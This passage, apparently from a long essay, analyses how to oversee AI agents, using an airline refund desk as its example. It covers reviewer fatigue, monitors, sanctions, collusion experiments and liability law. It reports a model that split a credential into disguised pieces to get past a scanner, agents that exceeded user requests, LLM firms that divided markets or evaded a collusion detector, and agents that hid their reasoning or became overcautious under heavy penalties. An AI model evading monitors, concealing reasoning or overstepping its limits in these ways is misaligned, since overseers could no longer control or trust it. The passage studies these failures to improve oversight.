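| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain, because after adjustment the 95% interval ran from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. People who saw a full log still approved a third of the unsafe requests.

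These volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Part of the reason may be that half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had frequent reminders to look for trouble. A clerk who sees one bad refund in fifty is closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

The result for logs also suggests roughly how long an audit would take. At 39 seconds a case, reading all of the airline's thousand daily refunds would take almost 11 hours, while reading 5% would take about half an hour. An auditor who reviews a refund after it is paid can't prevent the payment, but doesn't keep the customer waiting. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work that shows a risk in speeding up this reading. An interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster, but also made them confident when they were wrong.

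When approval requests are frequent or hard to interpret, people may stop reviewing them altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

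Asking less often is not enough to solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third wrote standing rules that allowed each type of action, forbade it, or required the agent to ask first.

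The group with standing rules saw about 11 requests, compared with 18 for the group asked to approve every action, but its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

A reviewer who sees more cases may recognise a smaller share of the violations among them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe. Suppose 20 bad refunds occur in a day, and ten of them are among the 50 riskiest cases. A supervisor who reads only those 50 cases and recognises 60% of the bad refunds in them catches six. If she reads 500 cases that include all 20, but is so tired that she recognises only 10%, she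 catches two. The paper's results come from modelling, not a study of human reviewers, so they don't show how many cases a supervisor at a real refund desk should read.

### Violations spread over several actions

A reviewer can detect some violations only by connecting several actions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

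A reviewer who samples single actions will almost never find a violation that spans several of them. If it spans two, a reviewer who reads a random 5% of actions will see both only 0.25% of the time, while one who reads 5% of complete cases will see both 5% of the time. The violation may still be hard to recognise. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people judged unsafe requests involving multi-step violations 30 times with the log and 30 times with the consequence screen, and they approved seven of the 30 in each group.

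Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods. During one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the scanner never processed it whole. The model stated in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

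OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long tasks, and that training them to retain instructions helped keep the model within bounds for longer. That fits the suggestion that lost information causes many failures in long tasks.

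OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had connected to other machines without a good reason and had tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI gave no counts, so the test doesn't provide a detection rate. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model may behave differently in a replay. Any airline that reruns a suspicious case faces the same difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents which vary their steps are harder to audit for compliance.

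### Models as reviewers

A software reviewer can read every case without tiring. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's performance stayed level however long the session lasted. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that recorded what the agent did and tracked which data the agent had used to make each file. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

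Monitors have done less well on real mistakes than on staged ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors of judgement, in which the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not necessarily authorise deleting its history.

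The same classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Even so, most of its alarms could be false. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones, and the classifier would block about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. That many false alarms is acceptable if the agent can try another way, but a principal shouldn't treat each alarm as proof that the agent misbehaved.

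Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excessive initiative, an honest mistake, hidden instructions from an attacker, or a goal of its own. Blocking the action works in all four cases, so a principal needs to know the reason only when deciding how to change the agent.

What the reviewer reads also affects its judgement. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at spotting excessive initiative. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but then the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly requested. At the refund desk, the reviewer should therefore see the customer's requests and the agent's actions, and should use the airline's own records to check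 the agent's claim that it followed the rules.

Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret than a controlled test. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm.

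A model that reviews another model may also share its misreadings. Hägele and colleagues cite research finding that models' errors become more alike as models get larger. If the agent and its reviewer both classify a forty-minute change as "significant", the reviewer will approve every wrong refund that results. The airline can test for shared errors by planting mistakes that its agent has actually made.

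### Judging the agent by its uncorrected work

Review improves the refunds that passengers receive, but it can also hide how well the agent is doing. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If the agent gets a share \(a\) of cases right and the reviewer corrects a share \(c\) of its errors, the share of correct results after review is

\[
a+(1-a)c.
\]

If an agent gets two-thirds of refunds right and a reviewer corrects 70% of its mistakes, 90% of the final refunds are correct. The result is the same if the agent gets only half right and the reviewer corrects 80% of its mistakes. An airline that looks only at the final refunds can't tell these agents apart. If it removes the reviewer because 90% seems good enough, the share of correct refunds falls to 50% with the weaker agent.

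The share of drafts a clerk approves depends on the clerk's ability to spot errors as well as the agent's accuracy. Suppose a clerk rejects 3% of the agent's draft refunds, and every rejected draft is wrong. If the clerk catches 60% of bad drafts, then 5% of all drafts are bad. If the clerk catches only 15%, then 20% are bad. The airline can plant known errors among the drafts, measure the share the clerk catches, and divide the rejection rate by that share to estimate the agent's error rate.

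Azevedo proposes recording results before and after correction at every handoff between parts of a system, then dividing the corrected success rate by the uncorrected one. In his main example, the rates are 0.90 and 0.667, so the system appears 35% more competent than the agent. Part of that gap comes from how he scores the agent. He assumes a true success rate of 0.80 and lowers it to 0.667 because evidence loses value as it ages. With 0.80 in the formula, the corrected rate would be 0.94, and the system would appear only about 18% more competent.

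In Azevedo's simulations, principals who relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. He tested the theory only on synthetic data and a partly reconstructed software project, with reviewers who always caught the same share of errors and agents that never adapted to the reviewers. The size of the effect in a real organisation is therefore unknown, but the problem follows from the arithmetic.

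To measure the uncorrected work, the airline has to save each proposed refund before a clerk changes it. A second reviewer can check a random sample of those proposals without seeing the clerk's decision. If the airline checks every large refund but only 5% of small ones, it should count each small refund in the sample 20 times. Otherwise the estimate will give large refunds too much weight, and an agent that struggles with them will look worse than it is.

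## Sanctions after the fact, and who can bear them

An airline that finds 5% of its agent's draft refunds are too large can choose among several sanctions that act on different things. It can ask the developer to penalise overpayments in training, threaten the agent with a penalty in its prompt, take away the agent's permission to issue payments, or seek compensation from the developer.

The theory of control after the act assumes that an agent weighs the penalty against the chance of detection before acting. A human clerk can do this, but an AI agent might not make the comparison at all.

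| Sanction | What it changes | Who weighs the penalty in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | How the model behaves afterwards | Possibly nobody |
| Threat in the prompt | The text the model reads | The agent, if it treats the threat as a reason |
| Loss of permissions, or replacement | What the agent can do next | Nobody has to |
| Liability | A firm's costs | The developer or the deployer |

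A penalty in training makes the penalised behaviour less likely, even if the model doesn't anticipate the penalty. The theory can still describe the result, because a well-trained agent may behave as if it had weighed the penalty beforehand. But training usually ends before the airline starts using the model. If the airline later finds a bad refund, it can tell the developer, but any penalty will affect only a later version.

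A threat in the prompt may or may not change how a fixed model behaves, and the model loses nothing if the airline carries it out. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o was not very sensitive to incentives in standard economic games, while reasoning models such as o3-mini came closer to maximising their payoffs. Both models are now old. A model that does weigh payoffs could also decide that breaking the rule is worth the fine.

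Withdrawing an agent's permissions prevents repeat violations without deterring anyone. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, and the airline detects 3% of violations and withdraws the agent after the first one it detects. An agent that breaks the rules in 2% of cases would last less than two days on average. One that breaks them in 0.1% of cases would last about 33 days, so the airline would eventually withdraw a good agent too. Since one violation is weak evidence of a high violation rate, a limit on the estimated rate makes more sense than withdrawal after the first detected violation. If the errors are confined to one kind of case, the airline can withdraw permission for those cases alone.

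Holding firms liable comes closest to meeting the theory's premise, because a firm can read the law, estimate its costs and change its agent. But the firm is then weighing the penalty for a mistake that its agent makes.

### Fines in a simulated market

An experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave the agents themselves something to lose. Language models ran two competing firms that sold the same two products in what economists call a Cournot market. Each round, a firm chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fell as the firms' combined output rose.

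Each model had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The models received the last 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept notes between rounds, but could not message each other. They could still earn more by dividing the market, each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that language models divided markets this way without any instruction to collude.

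The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, each prompt included a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices, and a warning that someone might monitor production decisions.

In the third, a program looked for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in step, quantities that stayed unusually similar, high concentration, and specialisation in one product. It responded with a warning, then fines, then suspension from the market. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm that diversified again could earn credits that reduced its penalties. Each round, each firm received a notice of its own status, its rival's status and the steps to recovery.

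The design assumes that each firm compares the gain from colluding with the expected penalty. If \(\Delta\pi\) is the extra profit per round from dividing the market, \(p\) the probability that the evidence triggers an escalation, and \(S\) the expected loss once it does, the sanctions deter a profit-maximising firm when

\[
pS\ge\Delta\pi.
\]

If dividing the market adds $300 a round and triggers an escalation 60% of the time, the sanction must cost the firm at least $500.

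Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. If one firm makes 80 units of a product and the other makes 5, it is 0.89. The researchers also measured each firm's specialisation, meaning how unevenly it divided its output between the products. They compared both figures with the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own output, and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Specialisation more than 150% above the equilibrium level was enough for a 4.

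| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average combined profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Each regime had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. Enforced sanctions lowered the average grade in all six pairings.

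The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. Severe runs fell from 45 to 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

The threat of a sanction rarely kept the firms from triggering the detector. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs. In the runs with sanctions, the first took effect around the fifth round on average. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come after the agents had received warnings or paid fines.

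### What the fines contributed

The experiment shows that the whole package worked in this market, but not how much the fines contributed. The notices in the third regime included advice to diversify across products, which is what the grades rewarded. No regime used those notices without fines. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, distinguishes sanctions from the arrangements that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The third regime included many of these arrangements along with the fines.

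The grades also depended on concentration and specialisation, two of the signs that triggered the sanctions, so a firm could improve its grade by learning to avoid the detector without otherwise competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. Combined profit fell by 16%, which is some separate evidence of stronger competition, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

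The detector had access to every firm's output in every round, while an airline that audits a sample checks only a fraction of its agent's work. The market was simulated and had only two firms. The researchers were testing their own framework, and they chose the size of the fines in pilot runs, although they fixed the design before collecting the reported results.

Outcomes are also imperfect evidence of collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how firms would react if a rival deviated, and that high prices can arise without anyone enforcing them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. The Cournot experiment partly answers this objection, because mixed pairs of agents colluded about as much as identical pairs.

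Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, hid the penalty to separate its effect from that of the advice. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, and Garra measured their average price in the last 50 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. They averaged 0.57 when the prompt told them not to undermine profitability. Adding a warning that the market was monitored reduced this to 0.24.

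In another condition, a simulated regulator deducted money from each firm's profit when prices stayed too high. The deduction was the firm's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection. The agents saw only the profit that remained, and their average price fell to 0.08. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and found no clear sign that they knew about the regulator.

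These agents could not have weighed a penalty they did not know about, so they were probably responding to the profits they had seen in earlier rounds. They needed a record of those rounds to do this, and the Cournot agents had one too. A refund agent with no memory of earlier calls never sees the consequences of its mistakes.

Garra tested one model, with seven runs in each condition, so the results are exploratory. Under a second prompt that encouraged aggressive pricing, the agents already priced slightly below the competitive level, so there was no overpricing for the penalties to correct. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered prices more than either the warning or the deductions did, but it also changed the market in which the agents competed.

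### Correction, persuasion and restitution

Other experiments suggest that the same intervention can affect agents differently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of oversight on pricing agents: recording their decisions, asking them once to revise a price, and vetoing a price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Asking for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 past the competitive level, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under every intervention.

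The agents' notes help explain the difference. GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's cap as a limit and stayed just below it, while DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated it as a target to exceed. Claude Sonnet 4 described the competitive price as its own discovery about the market. Anto and Vazquez also found that agents sometimes left strategic reasoning in their private notes out of their public justifications. An airline should therefore test a sanction on the model it uses and judge the result by the payments rather than the agent's explanations.

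*Learning to Behave* (Bojja and E, 2026) tested two Gemini-2.5 agents under five regimes in a Stackelberg market, where one firm moves first and the other responds. Without governance, the agents behaved in a predatory way only about 13% of the time, which Bojja and E attribute to the models' earlier training. Stating norms without enforcing them did little to change behaviour. Combining norms with intermittent enforcement improved behaviour, and the effect carried over to a new market, but Bojja and E describe the gains only as directional.

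This may be partly because there was little bad behaviour left to remove. The agents also settled into patterns early and kept to them. If other agents do the same, a sanction after hundreds of cases may do less than a correction in the first few.

Returning the proceeds of a violation can work even if the offender does not care about penalties. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, language models shared a simulated fishing ground, and one greedy outsider exhausted the fish within two or three rounds. Social pressure did not stop the collapse. When a majority vote could immediately return the offender's catch to the common pool, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families.

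Ejecting the outsider and returning the catch after a delay both worked less well. Two recent Anthropic models could partly restrain the outsider through conversation, but the voting rule did not depend on the outsider's willingness to listen. Each comparison used only eight runs with different random starting points, and the task was simple.

At the refund desk, restitution would mean cancelling a wrong payment before it leaves the airline's account. A one-day delay on payments would give an auditor time to do this, though passengers would wait longer for correct refunds. Restitution repairs the loss whether the agent misread the policy or typed the wrong amount. It doesn't help when nobody can undo the harm, as when an agent wrongly cancels a booking and the passenger misses a funeral.

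### What noisy penalties teach

For an agent that learns from experience, a rare penalty is much harder to learn from than a frequent one that averages the same amount per violation. Suppose breaking a rule gains the agent $20, the chance of detection is 5%, and the fine is $600. The fine averages $30 per violation, so breaking the rule loses $10 on average, and a clerk who knows these figures will comply.

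An agent that has to discover them has a 36% chance of breaking the rule 20 times without a single fine, and each of those violations looks like a success. If \(\mu\) is the average loss from a violation and \(\sigma\) is the standard deviation of that loss, the average loss becomes distinguishable from zero by the usual statistical standard after about

\[
n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2
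\]

violations. Here \(\mu\) is $10 and \(\sigma\) is about $131, so \(n\) is about 660. Doubling the fine to $1,200 reduces it to about 160, but no fine, however large, can bring it below 73, because a larger fine also makes the results more variable. Heavier penalties make up for rare detection only if the agent already knows about them.

Deducting $30 after every violation costs the agent the same on average as the $600 fine, but the agent loses money after its first violation. Similarly, the regulator in Garra's experiment deducted the expected damages every round instead of occasionally imposing a large fine. A developer can provide equally steady feedback by training on cases whose right answers it already knows, but an airline that audits 5% of real cases cannot.

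Execution errors add another kind of noise. Suppose a refund agent correctly decides on $42 and then types 420. If the developer penalises the whole attempt, training discourages the correct decision along with the slip. To avoid this, the developer can score the steps separately, giving credit for calculating $42 and a penalty for entering a different amount. The developer can also see from the separate scores whether the agent needs better judgement or better execution.

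Penalties for mistakes can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a correct refund, a penalty of \(D\) for a wrong one, and nothing for escalating. An agent that expects to be right with probability \(q\) does better by deciding the case itself only if

\[
q-D(1-q)>0,\quad\text{so}\quad q>\frac{D}{1+D}.
\]

With a penalty of 3, the agent should decide only when it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. An agent that is right 80% of the time but can't tell its good decisions from its bad ones would learn from a penalty of 9 to escalate every case, including the four in five it would have decided correctly.

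This caution is justified if a wrong refund really costs the airline nine times what a correct one is worth, but excessive if the developer set the penalty high to make up for weak detection or to prevent random errors. Penalties on visible behaviour can also teach an agent to conceal violations instead of avoiding them.

A penalty that grows with the size of the mistake has an advantage over a fixed one. In Huber and McCarty's model, a fixed penalty for exceeding a limit loses influence as execution errors grow (the compliance effect). Suppose instead that the penalty for a detected payment is \(k\) times the square of its distance from $50, in units of $10. If the agent aims at \(a\) and its largest error is \(\Omega\), the expected penalty on detection is

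\[
k\left(a^2+\frac{\Omega^2}{6}\right).
\]

The second term does not depend on where the agent aims, so larger errors raise the agent's penalties without weakening its reason to aim closer to $50. With a detection rate of 0.2 and an agent that prefers $60, the best aim is

\[
a=\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2k}.
\]

At \(k=5\), a payment $10 too high incurs the same penalty of 5 as in the earlier example, and the agent aims at about $54.40 regardless of how large its errors are. Under the fixed penalty, the airline could not get the agent to aim lower than $56.88 with errors of up to $20, or $58.44 with errors of up to $40.

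The drawback is that the penalty can be large. When errors reach $40, the expected penalty on detection is about 14, compared with 1.8 when they reach $10, and most of it is for slips that the agent cannot prevent by aiming differently. The total makes no difference to a software agent, but a firm that has to pay it may decide not to offer the service. That could be the right outcome if the agent is very unreliable.

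A 2005 model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington also supports penalties tied to the harm. According to Garra's summary, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually charges, while fixed fines alone do not change it.

Neither the Cournot experiment nor Garra's experiment tests the compliance effect, because neither varied the agents' execution errors along with the sanction. In the Cournot simulation, agents were also asked to correct malformed or impossible orders before the orders were carried out, which removed some of the errors that would matter at a refund desk.

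### Moving the penalty to a firm

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual methods of controlling human agents, such as incentives, will work well on artificial ones. An employer can motivate a person with money or promotion, but an AI agent maximises whatever its developers built it to maximise. A developer could make an agent care about its own resources, but this would create a conflict of interest whenever the agent worked for someone else, which is the problem that the law of agency tries to solve.

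Kolt also argues that incentives often target the wrong fault. They are designed for an agent that can do the job but would rather do something else, while an AI agent may be unable to do it. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies when it meets an unfamiliar situation. He notes that John Hendry made a similar point in 2002 about "honest incompetence" in human agents.

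Monitoring has its own difficulties in Kolt's account. Agents may act too fast, or in too many places at once, for people to follow, and the quality of some decisions is hard to judge even afterwards. AI monitors help with speed and scale, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Monitoring also only identifies problems, so someone still has to act on them.

Enforcement against a human agent can mean dismissal, legal penalties or damage to the agent's reputation. Kolt argues that dismissing an AI agent may be very costly once important work depends on it, and that fines and prison do not deter a system that values neither money nor freedom. An agent built to value its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

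These objections are strongest against penalties aimed at the agent itself. The Cournot agents did respond to a regime with fines, but their prompt told them to pursue profit, which fits Kolt's view that agents pursue what their designers specify. Giving a refund agent a balance to protect would be riskier, because it could do so by refusing valid claims. Kolt's worry about dismissal matters less for a refund agent of limited competence, as long as the airline keeps enough clerks to take over the agent's work.

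Kolt therefore asks which of the firms that design, supply and use agents should be liable, when, and what standard of care they should meet. Applying ordinary agency law unchanged could make matters worse, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control it has over the agent. A firm could then reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less.

Kolt proposes a more practical test based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant facts include who had the results of safety tests and who could change the agent's design or operation. If a refund agent overpays because the airline never defined a "significant" schedule change, the airline was best placed to prevent it. If the agent misplaces decimal points in every customer's payment form, the firm that supplies the agent can fix the fault for all customers at once.

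Kolt also draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, under which a principal can be liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would be a useful sanction against keeping an agent with a poor record. An airline that knows 5% of its agent's refunds are wrong, and keeps using it without checks, would struggle to claim it had taken care.

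The *Restatement* limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. The difficulty may be smaller for routine errors. An airline can foresee that an agent with a 5% error rate will make about 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, even if it can't foresee which passengers will receive the wrong refund. The limit is more of a problem for rare failures that no test had revealed.

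If only the deployer were liable, sanctions would fall on a firm that cannot change the underlying model. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a post by the makers of a legal compliance test, reports that 16 models took actions their own providers prohibit at rates ranging from 2% for Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3 in deliberately adversarial scenarios. The post argues that providers rely on deployers to prevent illegal uses, but deployers cannot make the models comply by instructing them and are liable anyway.

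That is a good argument for making providers share the liability, but deployers have some control too, because the same figures show a gap of 77 percentage points between models. A deployer that expects to pay for violations has a strong reason to choose its model carefully.

### Firms that cannot pay

Liability gives a firm a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer can cut the annual chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1% by spending $60,000 a year on testing. The testing is worth buying because it lowers the expected harm by $100,000 a year. A developer with more than $10 million in assets would pay for the tests because its expected damages would fall by the same amount.

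A developer with only $2 million in assets would go bankrupt after the accident whatever the court awarded. The testing would save it only 1% of $2 million, or $20,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $60,000 on testing. Raising the damages to $20 million would not change that incentive, and the victims would still recover at most a fifth of their loss. This is one reason to combine liability with safety requirements that apply before an accident.

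Kolt's test, which considers a firm's resources as well as its ability to prevent harm, would let a court hold another firm in the chain liable. If the airline has to pay whatever a small developer cannot, it has a reason to ask for test results before it buys the agent. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. In the example, an insurer that could verify the tests could charge $100,000 less for cover, which is enough to make the small developer pay for the tests. If the insurer could not verify them, it would charge careful and careless developers the same.

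The standard of care can also affect which firms build agents. Agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard, and Kolt considers what would happen if courts did the same with specialised AI agents. Large developers might avoid the extra liability by not building them. Smaller companies might build them instead, with less money for safety and for compensating victims.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. As adopted, it requires member states to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a passenger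 whose only complaint is a wrong refund. If a liable firm is insolvent, the directive allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes but does not require it.

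## Dividing the work between rules, escalation and audit

An airline can write the answer to a refund question into the agent's specification in advance, have the agent pass the case to a person when it comes up, or let the agent decide and check the decision later. How much it should rely on each depends on how often the question arises, how well the agent recognises it, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

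### When to give a rule its content

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by timing. In his terms, a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a judge applies it to what they did. "Refund in full if the departure moves by three hours or more" is a rule, while "Refund in full after a significant change" is a standard if a supervisor decides later what was significant. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the amount of detail as a separate question. A rule can have one threshold or forty, and a supervisor who judges cases afterwards can use a simple test or an elaborate one.

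A rule costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, but less to apply, because the people who act on it and judge it don't have to work out the answer each time. A rule therefore saves money when the same question comes up often. Suppose the airline spends $3,000 of staff time defining "significant", and leaving it undefined causes $1.50 of extra work per schedule change. The definition pays for itself after 2,000 changes. The airline can leave a rare event, such as a volcanic eruption that closes airports once in a decade, for a person to decide when it happens.

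The argument assumes that people who know what a rule requires will act on that knowledge. An agent of limited competence may not, and each added rule can lower its compliance with the others. Kaplow's drafting cost arises once, but this cost arises in every case. With \(N\) cases and a drafting cost of \(F\), the earlier condition for adding a rule becomes

\[
N\,(p\,r\,H-n\,d\,c)>F.
\]

Frequent cases favour writing a rule only if the agent can handle another one. In the earlier example, a rule that closed a $150 gap saved a net 39 cents per case when 12 other rules applied. At that rate, it would take about 7,700 cases, or eight days of requests, to recover a drafting cost of $3,000. With 40 other rules, the same rule loses $1.85 per case, so more cases only increase the loss.

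An agent also learns less from working under a standard than a clerk does. A clerk who hears that a supervisor overturned one of her refunds can remember the ruling next time, but a deployed model usually can't unless the airline adds it to the model's instructions, which turns the standard into a rule.

Escalation falls between Kaplow's rules and standards. A person decides what the standard requires after the case has arisen but before anyone has acted on it. The airline pays for judgement only in the cases that reach a person, and the agent doesn't have to guess what that person would decide, though it does have to recognise which cases need one.

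### Minimum standards and later penalties

Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) examines when society should rely on safety rules, on liability after an accident, or on both. In his model, a party spends \(x\) on care, which lowers the probability \(p(x)\) of an accident that would do harm \(h\). The ideal level of care minimises \(x+p(x)h\), so parties that could do more harm should take more care.

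Liability alone produces too little care. If the victim sues with probability \(q\) and the party can lose no more than its assets \(y\), the party minimises

\[
x+p(x)\,q\min(h,y).
\]

Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator knows how potential harm varies across parties but not how much harm each one could do, so it has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard suits a party of average risk, which makes it too strict for safer parties and too lax for more dangerous ones.

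When a regulator combines a standard of care with liability, the more dangerous parties take more care than the standard requires because they fear liability. The regulator can then lower the standard and spare the safer parties some unnecessary expense. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires spending $86 on care.

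| Each party's assets | Chance that the victim sues | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86 |

In the last row, the threat of liability is too weak to make any party exceed the standard, so lowering the standard would gain nothing. Later penalties can replace strict rules only if they are strong enough to change behaviour.

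Shavell's basic model assumes that parties know their own risks. He then considers a case in which the regulator knows one component of the harm and the parties can only estimate it. If the parties have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $70 when they estimate that component correctly. It rises to $81 when they underestimate it by $10,000. When they overestimate it by $10,000, no standard is needed, because they already take enough care.

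The model implies different rules for the two relationships at the refund desk. An airline regulator deals with firms that have assets and know their own operations, so a modest minimum standard backed by liability makes sense. The airline supervises an agent with no assets, so \(y=0\), the second term in the formula disappears, and the threat of liability produces no care. Unless something else makes the agent respond to penalties, the airline should write the rule as if no penalty existed. The airline also has less reason to leave room for the agent's judgment, because the agent may understand the case less well than the people who wrote the policy.

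The airline can still use an audit to find and correct mistakes, but not to deter them. An audit also lacks liability's advantage in administrative cost, which Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counts among the four factors that decide between liability and regulation. Courts have to act only when harm has occurred, as the earlier paper points out, but an airline pays for an audit whether or not anything has gone wrong.

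### A thousand refund requests

Suppose 1,000 refund requests arrive in a day. The written rule gives the right answer in 950 of them, and the other 50 are exceptions, such as a short delay that made a passenger miss the last ferry home. The agent applies the rule correctly 98% of the time. It recognises 60% of the exceptions and mistakes 5% of the ordinary cases for exceptions.

If the airline tells the agent to always follow the rule, the agent makes 19 mistakes in the ordinary cases and gets all 50 exceptions wrong. If the agent may depart from the rule whenever it sees an exception, it gets 30 exceptions right and misses 20. But it also wrongly departs from the rule in about 48 ordinary cases and makes about 18 mistakes in the other ordinary cases. The total number of errors rises from 69 to about 86.

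In the third possibility, the agent passes every exception it sees to a person, who decides correctly. The 48 false alarms then take some of the person's time but do no other harm.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Cases a person reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always follows the rule | 69 | 0 |
| The agent acts on the exceptions it sees | 86 | 0 |
| The agent escalates the exceptions it sees | 38 | 78 |
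| The same, with a random audit of 10% of the other cases | 38, of which the audit finds 4 | 170 |

Letting the agent act on its own exceptions makes matters worse because ordinary cases are so much more common. Let \(e\) be the share of cases that are exceptions, \(d\) the share of exceptions that the agent spots, and \(f\) its false-alarm rate in ordinary cases. Ignoring the 2% of slips, a strict rule produces errors in a share \(e\) of cases. Discretion produces errors in a share \(e(1-d)+(1-e)f\). Discretion is better when

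\[
(1-e)f<e\,d,\quad\text{so}\quad f<\frac{e}{1-e}\,d.
\]

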